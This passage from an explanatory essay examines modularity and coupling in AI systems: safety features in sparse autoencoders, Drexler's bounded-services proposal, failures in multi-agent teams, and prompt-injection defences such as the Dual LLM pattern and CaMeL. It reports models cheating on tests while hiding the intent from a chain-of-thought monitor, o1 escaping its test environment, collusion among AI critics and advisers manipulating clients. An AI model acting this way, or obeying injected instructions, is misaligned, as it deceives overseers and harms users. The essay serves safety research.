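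Upadhyaya and Sikdar used sparse autoencoders at every layer. For each language, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. They compared safety features with language features in two ways. First, they used the overlap measure that Han and colleagues used for sets of neurons, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one set. Two sets of five with one feature in common have an overlap of 1/9, or about 0.11. Second, they found the language feature closest in direction to each safety feature, measured by cosine similarity, and averaged the five results. Two different features can point in nearly the same direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so removing activity along one also removes much of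 the activity along the other, even though the overlap is zero.

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, early layers contained almost no information about whether the answer would be harmful, and most of this information appeared in the last third of the layers. In Llama and Qwen, harm features were most similar to language features in those late layers, with average similarities of 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma, the similarity in the late layers was only 0.08 to 0.13, and six of the eight languages had no overlap. Different languages shared safety features mostly in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but in the late layers of Qwen. English shared the fewest safety features in the late layers of every model, although researchers often use it as the source when they transfer safety behaviour to other languages.

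Upadhyaya and Sikdar could not establish why the models differ. Part of the difference may come from the autoencoders they used. They trained their own for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma they used Google's, which had a different design and was trained on the version of the model before instruction training. The paper is also inconsistent about whether harm features or harmless features depend more on language.

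They used ablation to test whether the similarity matters. In one experiment, they set the five harm features for Hindi to zero while each model wrote the first 100 tokens of its answer. Harmful answers fell from 27 to 8 per cent in Llama, from 51 to 20 per cent in Qwen and from 11 to 8 per cent in Gemma. Llama and Qwen often stopped writing in Hindi. Gemma did not, but this difference is hard to interpret because the ablation had little effect of any kind in Gemma. The judges counted incoherent answers as harmless, so some of the drop in harmful answers in Llama and Qwen may have come from broken text.

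A second experiment is more informative because it used one model, Llama, and the rate of harmful answers fell by about 7 percentage points in every language.

| Language | Similarity of harm and language features | Harmful answers before and after | Shift away from the language | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.18 | 12.2% → 5.1% | 0.04 | 92.6% |
| Arabic | 0.33 | 20.9% → 13.6% | 0.11 | 88.2% |
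| Chinese | 0.41 | 28.5% → 21.7% | 0.23 | 80.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 26.5% → 19.6% | 0.20 | 80.0% |

The side effects were larger where the directions were more similar, except that Chinese and Vietnamese were in reverse order for the shift in language. Four languages are too few to rule out other causes, such as Llama being better at English to begin with.

The best evidence that the overlap is causal comes from a control in Qwen. Upadhyaya and Sikdar disabled harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced its harm features with those for Chinese. The proportion of lines in Vietnamese fell by 0.61, and harmful answers fell by 4.0 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment with safety features whose directions were almost unrelated to language, the proportion of Vietnamese changed by only about 0.01, while harmful answers still fell by 2.4 points. In this case, a good part of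 the safety effect could be separated from language, but only by choosing the features for that purpose. The experiment covers one pair of languages at one layer, and it doesn't show how the overlap arose.

### When coupling helps

Because behaviours are entangled, a local change can have effects that developers don't think to test for. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code has little reason to test the model's answers about marriage or politics. A safety edit that appears to work in English may make the model answer Vietnamese users in the wrong language.

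The same coupling can also spread good behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps, with four correct examples in each. Secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice, an unrelated subject, lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so training on an unrelated subject undid the broad misalignment more easily than the original coding habit.

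The speed of this recovery may depend on superficial details of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated good and bad financial advice when training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the team made the lengths match. The team used a different model and different data from OpenAI, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but someone should repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of equal length.

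Coupling is useful because developers can't write training examples for every situation a model will meet, so they rely on good behaviour in some situations carrying over to others. If honesty about medicine and honesty about tax were separate modules, training one wouldn't improve the other. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite an example in which a refusal direction that researchers extracted from English also worked in 14 languages.

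If a safety behaviour were confined to a small part of a model, an inspector would have less to examine, and a developer could try to protect that part while changing the rest. But the behaviour would also be easier to lose. Researchers have found that disturbing a small part of some models can greatly weaken their tendency to refuse harmful requests. A developer who keeps virology knowledge in a removable module may therefore still want honesty and caution spread throughout the model, so that they influence every subject and no single deletion removes them.

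## The proposal to build advanced AI from bounded services

The modules discussed so far lie inside a single network. Developers can also draw boundaries between AI systems by giving each system one job and controlling what passes from one to the next. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that people could get the benefits of superhuman AI this way without building a single agent with broad aims. Since then, individual language models have become able to translate, write code and plan, which strengthens some of his premises and weakens others.

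### Services in place of an agent

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns it in another language and stops. Each task is bounded, with limited time and resources, and each service interacts with others through a defined interface, much like Parnas's software modules. Large services call on smaller ones. Some services design, build and test new AI systems, so AI can keep improving without any system rewriting itself. Drexler called the collection comprehensive AI services.

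He was responding to a common worry that almost any open-ended goal gives a powerful agent reasons to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and resist changes to its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this instrumental convergence. Even an agent with a goal that sounds narrow, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could benefit from turning everything within reach into chess computers.

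### The argument for safety

Drexler starts from the claim that practical work divides into bounded tasks. Even a goal as large as curing cancer consists in practice of running experiments, modelling cells, reviewing proposals, allocating money and treating patients. Regulators and hospitals already oversee several of these tasks.

He then argues that a system built for a bounded task has no use for power. Owning more computers next year won't improve the sentence a translation system is working on now. This holds however intelligent the system is, because in principle any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. If developers also penalise computing time, optimisation should remove planning that doesn't help with the task.

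This premise now looks weaker than it did in 2019. A language model fine-tuned for one job keeps most of its general abilities, and the insecure-code experiments showed that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves outside that task. Training a system on a bounded task therefore doesn't guarantee that its aims will be bounded.

The proposal also assumes that combining many services need not create one large agent. Services can compete for the same task or criticise one another's work, and a group with conflicting goals need not act as if it were maximising any single goal. A client can also consult one service and then its rival, which is impossible with a single agent.

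Boundaries also give developers some control over systems they can't interpret. Developers can decide what information a service receives, whether it keeps memory between tasks, and how much computation it may use. A service can't pass on information that it never had and can't infer, even if nobody understands the code it communicates in.

Finally, Drexler argues that services can check one another because collusion is fragile. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history and interact repeatedly. Developers can make it harder by using many different systems, giving them different information and wiping their memories after each task. A deception then fails if any one critic exposes it.

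The strength of this last premise depends on how different the critics are. Suppose three critics each miss a certain kind of flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they are copies of one model and always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 20 per cent, so the copies are coupled even if they never exchange a message.

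### Design, evaluation and choice

Drexler's main example is a system that helps engineers design things. One component talks with the client about what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications. The best candidates then go through further screening and comparison with competing designs before anyone builds them. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about a particular state of the world.

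In Drexler's proposal, people keep the final choice of strategy. He accepts that machines will take over decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. But he thinks people usually have time to choose a strategy, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. A strategy chosen slowly can still provide for fast action. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for an immediate response to an attack.

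An adviser could still manipulate the person who chooses. Leaving aside what happens if the client rejects the advice, its expected result is

expected result = (probability that the client accepts) × (value if the client accepts).

Drexler proposes training an adviser on the value a plan would have if the client accepted it, ignoring the chance of acceptance. Training on results would count both, which can reward misleading presentation. For example, suppose plan A is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance when presented honestly. Plan B is worth only 7, but a misleading presentation raises its chance to 90 per cent. The expected results are 5 for A and 6.3 for B, so training on results would favour the misleading presentation. Under Drexler's proposal, plan A scores higher and the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. He concedes that market competition may still favour advisers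 whose advice is merely appealing.

Drexler adapted the proposal to language models in 2023 and called the result an open agency. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget and a schedule. He separates these roles, but the same large model could fill all of them. That makes the design easy to build, but it weakens the argument from diversity. If fine-tuning gave that model a malicious character, the planner, the critic and the worker could all become malicious at once.

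### Supervising the steps

Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, made a related case for dividing up reasoning. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun compared two ways to train and judge an AI system. Outcome supervision rewards a good final result, however the system reached it. In process supervision, people check that each step makes sense by itself. They preferred process supervision because the outcome of a long-term plan may arrive too late to correct anything, and because a system rewarded for results may learn to make results look good.

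Ought tested whether such a system could also be accurate. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues wrote programs that answered questions about scientific papers through a series of separate calls to a language model. When an answer was wrong, a person looked through a record of the calls to find the step that had failed. They then improved that step, for example by splitting it further or giving the model more context, and ran the program again.

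In all three tasks, accuracy was higher than with a program that divided the task less. It rose from 25 to 65 per cent for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53 to 70 per cent for judging how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent for answering questions about papers on language processing. Visible intermediate steps helped people find and repair faults, which is one of the main benefits engineers expect from modules.

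The experiments measured accuracy rather than safety, and people divided up the tasks by hand. Because the experiments used models from early 2023 or earlier, they don't show that dividing up a task still works better than giving the whole task to a current model. Reppert and colleagues thought the workflow would need automation to keep up with harder tasks.

### Can services compete with agents?

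In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system could do everything. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep and constantly update an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how separate services would share it. An advanced system might well have modules, but training would probably find better ones than people could specify. Requiring every module to have a role that people understand could therefore make the system much less capable. Without that requirement, the idea of a service loses its meaning, because each lobe of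 the human brain could count as one.

The earlier results on trained networks give this objection some support. Training produces partly separate functions, but they seldom match boundaries that people chose in advance, such as academic subjects. The removable knowledge modules are a counterexample, since developers imposed such boundaries with little loss in performance, at least in small models.

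Ngo also asked what would combine the services. An overseer that can assemble them for any new task needs a broad understanding of the world, and it may have to monitor a plan for months. If it has a goal of its own, it can use all the services to pursue that goal. He expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would also consist of bounded services, but they would still disagree about whether a system divided this way can compete.

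Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had made a more general economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information, such as a prediction, and leaves every action to people. Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act and learn from the consequences. Competition would then push developers towards agents even if tools were safer.

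Part of this objection doesn't apply to Drexler's proposal, because its services may include agents as long as their tasks are bounded. He also argued that a flexible set of services could do anything a general agent could, so nobody would gain much by building the riskier system. But he expected people to build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it, partly because many dream of doing so.

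The critics have been largely right about demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying to make their models act more independently because customers want this. It adds that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This does not settle whether a well-organised set of bounded agents would be less useful than one general agent. Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents address that question more directly.

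Ngo thought that services would be significantly less likely than unified agents to cause a catastrophe if both existed. But he doubted whether people would keep using services once they could build something more efficient.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

A combination of services may be harmful even if each service is harmless alone. Drexler acknowledges that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that no sharp line separates a collection of services from an agent. He calls for more research on the conditions that would prevent such behaviour.

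One of his suggested safeguards is to monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery. If it also asked for help with making nerve poisons, the combination should trigger a warning, even if every service had a legitimate use. But this works only if someone can see all the requests together. If a user spread them over several companies, each company would see only a part that looked innocent.

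People can also create the dangerous combination on purpose. Ngo imagines a company whose AI gives better strategic advice than its chief executive and whose other AI systems carry out the strategy better than its staff. The owners then have little reason to keep people involved, and may give the combined system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Defined interfaces would not prevent this, because each service would be working as intended.

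### Plans in readable text

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini offered another reason for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a language model inside a scaffold that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The model reads these sentences, reasons about them and writes new ones. A developer can therefore state a goal in English instead of trying to express it as a numerical reward, and an inspector can read the plan before the agent acts.

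The argument holds only if the sentences control what the agent does. If the model has tendencies that never appear in the text, an inspector may approve a plan and still misjudge the agent. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely, since it can reward successful behaviour whether or not the written reasons for it are accurate. Many developers now use it extensively to train models to reason.

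In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning matched their behaviour. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, so an inspector who read only the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

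A model's written reasoning can still reveal misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught much more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the team trained the first model to avoid reasoning that looked bad, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention, which made its reasoning less useful for oversight.

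A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation or work out a complicated plan without notes. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when the task required written reasoning. This is encouraging for oversight of ambitious plans, although more capable models may need fewer notes.

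Models also differ in how much their written reasoning reveals, as the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 show. A developer who replaces the model in an agent system could therefore weaken oversight even if every interface stays the same.

Drexler's version depends less on honest reasoning because it relies on the text that passes between parts. He points out that a plan must at least make sense to the components that carry it out, and that people can reject poorly explained plans. If a planner can only send written instructions to a separate worker, and the worker has no other source of orders, an inspector can judge those instructions on their merits, whatever the planner's unwritten reasons were. The worker may still interpret them unexpectedly, and two copies of one model might find meanings in a message that a person would miss. Readable messages are therefore a better basis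 for oversight when software also limits what each part can receive and do.

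## Measuring dependence and error spread in teams of agents

If Drexler's argument is right, agents with separate jobs should catch one another's mistakes, and narrow channels should keep a mistake from spreading. Researchers can test part of this by changing which agents receive messages from which others while keeping the models and tasks the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test across 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and one of five arrangements of agents.

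### Five arrangements of agents

A single agent sees its whole history as it reasons and uses tools. Each team had three working agents, and each saw only its own history and the messages it received. Centralised and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, an agent that assigned subtasks and checked the answers.

| Arrangement | How information passes | Success | Turns per task | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification |
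|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent sees everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents read one another's arguments in rounds of debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
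| Hybrid | Workers report to the orchestrator and also exchange some messages directly | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The tasks were financial analysis, web research, office work, planning in the game Minecraft, fixing bugs in real software, and running a computer from the command line. The success rates in the table appear to be averages over only the first four. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

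Kim and colleagues measured the cost of coordination by the extra turns a team took:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) ÷ single agent's turns.

For hybrid teams this is (44.3 − 7.2) ÷ 7.2, or 515 per cent. All arrangements had the same total reasoning budget, so a team that took more turns could do less reasoning in each. The paper also reports that single agents had about five times as many successes per token as hybrid teams. That can't be right if both used the same number of tokens and succeeded about equally often, unless the two counts include different tokens.

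### Two meanings of error amplification

The paper defines error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. With the success rates above, it is 63.0 ÷ 53.4, or 1.18, for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the others. (The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3.)

The trace-level factor in the table estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. A value of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already fail on more than half the tasks.

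The factor of 17.2 also probably doesn't measure how errors spread, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how far a fault will travel. Independent agents don't send each other anything, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in their runs, so no error could have passed from one agent to the next. In a regression over all 260 configurations, the factor had no detectable effect of its own on success.

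The counts of factual errors are easier to interpret. Teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6 per cent more. Agents overlooked facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1 per cent in independent teams, 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised teams. But communication also caused errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

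### Where teams helped

The average success rates hide large differences between tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

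On the command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time, independent teams 35.0 per cent and centralised teams 27.8 per cent. Hybrid teams did better than the other teams at planning and fixing software, but worse than single agents.

Financial questions divide well among agents because one can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings, and the orchestrator can then combine their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. This supports Ngo's doubt that every complex task divides neatly.

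Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule fits most of the table, although decentralised teams did better than single agents at office work. The statistical support is weaker than the paper claims. The regression term that tests the rule multiplies single-agent success by a measure of team size, and it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The paper cites the result for a different term as confirmation, but that term shows only that teams do better where single agents do well.

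The formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. But when tested on three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, which was wrong in all three cases. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of those results has an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points.

Adding agents to a team doesn't keep improving its results. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tried one, three, five and seven agents on command-line tasks and got the best results with five. Each larger team also had new roles and feedback loops, so the number of agents was not the only difference. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as teams grew.

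### Failures between agents

Success rates don't show where a team went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures from the records of seven agent systems. Expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 records, with agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the full collection of more than 1,600 records.

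System design is the largest category, with 44.2 per cent of failures, and includes agents that ignore their assigned role or repeat steps. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3 per cent. The remaining 23.5 per cent are failures to check the work, such as stopping early or approving a wrong result. Cemri and colleagues also tested a change to one system's workflow, which raised its success rate by 9.4 per cent.

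The 32.3 per cent figure probably overstates how many failures depend on having several agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which gives the same total, attributes only 0.8 points to agents that withheld information and 1.9 points to agents that ignored another's input. The category also includes drifting off the task and failing to ask for clarification, which a single agent can also do. A comparison with single agents on the same tasks would show how many failures teamwork adds.

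The labels are uncertain too. An earlier version of the study put the share between agents at 36.9 per cent, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models used as judges can disagree about why a team failed, even when given the same answer and definitions.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and hold private information. These stronger boundaries rule out three kinds of failure in Cemri and colleagues' catalogue, including lost conversation history, because those failures require a shared process. They also introduce failures that arise only when agents have private information or serve different people.

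### Outputs that become alike

Agents can depend on one another even when nothing goes wrong. The coupling amplification factor (CAF), proposed by Zewen Liu, is meant to measure this dependence. In its most direct version,

CAF = (average divergence between agents' outputs with communication) ÷ (average divergence without it).

Each output is a set of probabilities for possible answers. The divergence between two outputs is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both. If communication lowers the average divergence from 0.20 to 0.12, the CAF is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6, so the outputs have become more alike. The name is misleading here, because a CAF further below 1 means a stronger pull towards agreement.

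*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) defines this pairwise version, but the best-controlled experiment, in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026), uses a different one. Liu gave five GPT-4o agents different personas, such as activist and traditionalist, and had them estimate probabilities for five categories of gender stereotyping at work. In some rounds, the prompt included the agent's own earlier answer and the average of the other agents' answers. The CAF was 0.80 over 30 runs with this communication, compared with 0.98 without communication and 1.08 when irrelevant text from Wikipedia replaced the other agents' answers.

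In that experiment, however, divergence means how far each agent moved from its previous answer after blending with the others. An agent that saw its old answer and repeated it would lower the CAF even if the other agents had no influence on it. Liu acknowledges this and treats the fall below 1 as an upper limit on the influence of other agents. A control that showed agents only their own answers would show how much of the fall comes from this repetition.

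Other results show that the measure is fragile. With three agents instead of five, the CAF was 1.14, which suggests the opposite effect. A DeepSeek model scored 0.034, mostly because it had to answer in a rigid format with its reasoning switched off. In *The Contagion Tensor*, a simulation gave 0.88, a test with only five runs gave 3.30, and longer tests with better controls gave about 1.0.

Liu found a fault in the simulation by ablation. Agents that processed images appeared to have a CAF of 1.40, but this fell to 0.87 when Liu switched off a module that added random changes to their answers. A later test on GPT-4o-mini with real images gave 1.72. The CAF in that test measures how far answers are from equal probabilities, with isolated agents reading text as the baseline, so the images may have raised it just by making answers more definite. When *BOUNDARY_SYNC* compared image-reading agents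 with isolated agents that also read images, the CAF was 0.83.

Similarity between agents' outputs is also a poor sign of communication on its own. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of those outputs was 0.48 in independent teams and 0.50 in decentralised ones. Copies of one model can agree without communicating, which is why Drexler wanted a variety of critics.

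Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. Almost all of the mixed teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the experiment tested the effect of combining unequal models more than the effect of combining models that make different mistakes.

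### Influence and coordination

A regression can measure influence more directly. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model play six group games for 20 rounds. The agents couldn't send messages, but the researchers chose which agents could see which others' past moves. In outline, their test is

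change in an agent's move = β × (earlier moves of the agents it observes) + (trend in the whole group) + noise.

A positive β means that agents imitate those they observe, and a negative β means that they avoid doing the same. The trend is necessary because every agent sees a summary of the previous round. Without it, agents reacting to the same summary would seem to influence one another. Ilami and Heydari found a significant effect in all six games. Agents imitated one another in five and avoided one another's choices in the sixth, where a venue is enjoyable only when few others go. Avoidance makes outputs less alike, so anyone who judges dependence by similarity could mistake it for independence.

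A regression of this kind adds up the influence of each observed agent, so it can miss dependence that appears only in combinations. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used information theory to look for it. The information that two agents' choices carry about the group's next result divides into four parts:

total information = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

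Suppose A and B each choose left or right at random, and the result depends only on whether they chose the same side. Neither choice alone gives any information about the result, but the two together determine it, so all of the information is synergistic. If B always copies A and the result depends on A's choice, all of the information is redundant.

In Riedl's task, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low, not the other guesses or the size of the group. According to the summary in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups with no special instructions had strong synergy over time but little alignment. Telling agents to think about the other agents made the groups' behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when agents were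 both aligned and different from one another.

These agents coordinated without exchanging messages, through the feedback they all received. Blocking direct communication may therefore leave agents coupled. But the evidence comes from a simple guessing game, and estimating synergy takes a lot of data because short runs can produce apparent patterns by chance. The test also can't distinguish coordination on a useful goal from coordination on a harmful one.

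### A planner, a memory and a checker

For a designer, the more practical question is which parts of a scaffold depend on which. The interaction effect can answer it. This is the damage from removing two parts together minus the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Suppose an agent scaffold has a planner, a memory that stores notes from earlier tasks, and a checker that reviews each action before it happens. The designer runs it on 100 tasks in each of four conditions and counts the failed tasks and the runs that included a harmful action, such as sending private data to a stranger. The numbers are invented.

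| Parts removed | Failed tasks | Runs with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Memory | 22 | 1 |
| Checker | 18 | 16 |
| Memory and checker | 45 | 2 |

For failed tasks, removing the memory does 12 units of damage, removing the checker does 8, and removing both does 35. The interaction effect is

I = 35 − 12 − 8 = +15.

The agent's notes prevent many of the mistakes a checker would otherwise have to catch. When the agent works without its notes, the checker catches many of the resulting mistakes.

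For harmful actions, the changes are −5, +10 and −4, so

I = −4 − (−5) − 10 = −9.

The memory helps the agent finish its tasks but also causes harm, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in the notes. The checker prevents harm in ten runs with the memory and in only one without it. A designer who measured only failed tasks would keep the memory, unaware that it was the main source of danger.

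The interaction between the planner and the memory could also be negative. If only the planner reads the memory's notes, removing the planner might raise failures from 10 to 30, and removing both would also give 30, because the memory affects the result only through the planner. If removing the memory alone adds 12 failures, the interaction is 20 − 20 − 12 = −12.

As with neurons, the result depends on how a part is removed. The designer could replace the checker with one that approves everything, the memory with blank notes and the planner with one fixed plan. An agent that expects notes and finds none may waste time searching for them, which would exaggerate the damage.

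Sample size matters even more, because the calculation combines the random error of four conditions. With 100 tasks per condition, the interaction of +15 has a 95 per cent range of about −1 to +31, assuming independent runs. With 1,000 tasks per condition, the range would be about +10 to +20. Twenty tasks per configuration, as in part of Kim and colleagues' study, would be far too few.

### Task failure and harm

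None of these measures has been shown to predict harmful actions. Kim and colleagues recorded whether teams finished their tasks, Cemri and colleagues recorded why teams failed, and the CAF measures how much outputs change. A team can fail harmlessly by giving up, and a team that breaks into a computer efficiently would score well on coordination. Researchers also can't learn much from these measures about channels they don't know exist. Agents used such channels in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

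Ilami and Heydari came closest to measuring harm, because they also recorded the group's total payoff. Letting agents see more of one another's moves usually raised the payoff or left it unchanged when imitation served the group, but tended to lower it when individual and group interests conflicted. In a game where each agent could benefit from a common fund without contributing, groups did best when agents could not observe one another. β therefore doesn't predict whether influence will help or harm the group unless the agents' incentives are known.

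They also compared four networks with the same number of links. The most modular, two communities joined by a narrow bridge, was reliably the worst in games with conflicting interests, apparently because harmful behaviour became established inside a community and the rest of the group did little to dislodge it. In the other games, the choice of network hardly mattered.

This is a counterexample to the idea that modular wiring always keeps harm from spreading, but the evidence is narrow. All the agents were copies of one small model, and the networks differed in several properties besides modularity. Comparing the two kinds of game gave p = 0.05, the lowest value the test can produce with three games in each group.

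### What isolation does to error correction

Kim and colleagues' arrangements allow a rough interaction calculation with real data. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers. Removing the direct messages gives a centralised team, removing the orchestrator gives a decentralised one, and removing both gives an independent one. From the average success rates, the changes in failure are −1.1, −2.5 and +8.2 percentage points, so

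I = 8.2 − (−1.1) − (−2.5) = +11.8.

Removing either channel alone did not lower average success, but removing both made the team much worse. The interaction was also positive, at roughly 5 to 10 points, when calculated separately for financial analysis, office work, planning and software. These figures are only approximate because the arrangements also differ in other ways, such as the number of rounds. They still suggest that a developer can safely remove some coupling as long as one route for correction remains.

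Communication doesn't always correct errors, though. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, where agents worked in sequence, later agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast because none of them had checked the evidence.

In Kim and colleagues' study, centralised teams overlooked the fewest facts and had the fewest coordination failures among the teams that communicated, although their workers couldn't talk to one another. But every worker depends on the orchestrator, so a mistaken or malicious instruction that reaches the orchestrator can reach all of them.

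## Separating an agent's plan from untrusted data

A malicious instruction can reach an orchestrator, or an agent working alone, in an ordinary email. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest messages, and one of them contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox. The language model receives the request and the message as a single stream of text, so it may obey the message as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection. The agent treats text from outside as an instruction, so its actions depend on whatever it happens to read.

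Developers can train models to ignore instructions in untrusted data, or filter those instructions out, but neither method is guaranteed to work. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks isn't good enough, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the models as they are and changes the scaffold so that outside text can't alter the agent's plan.

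### Two models and a controller

The idea goes back to Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

To summarise an email, the privileged model requests the latest message. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives neither text, much as a module in Parnas's design has no access to how another module stores its data. Willison allowed the privileged model to receive the quarantined model's output only when software can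 check it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and it fails if a single mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model. The CaMeL paper adds that the quarantined model can still return a wrong value, such as an attacker's email address, and the controller will use it without checking where it came from.

### One request, step by step

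In CaMeL's main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

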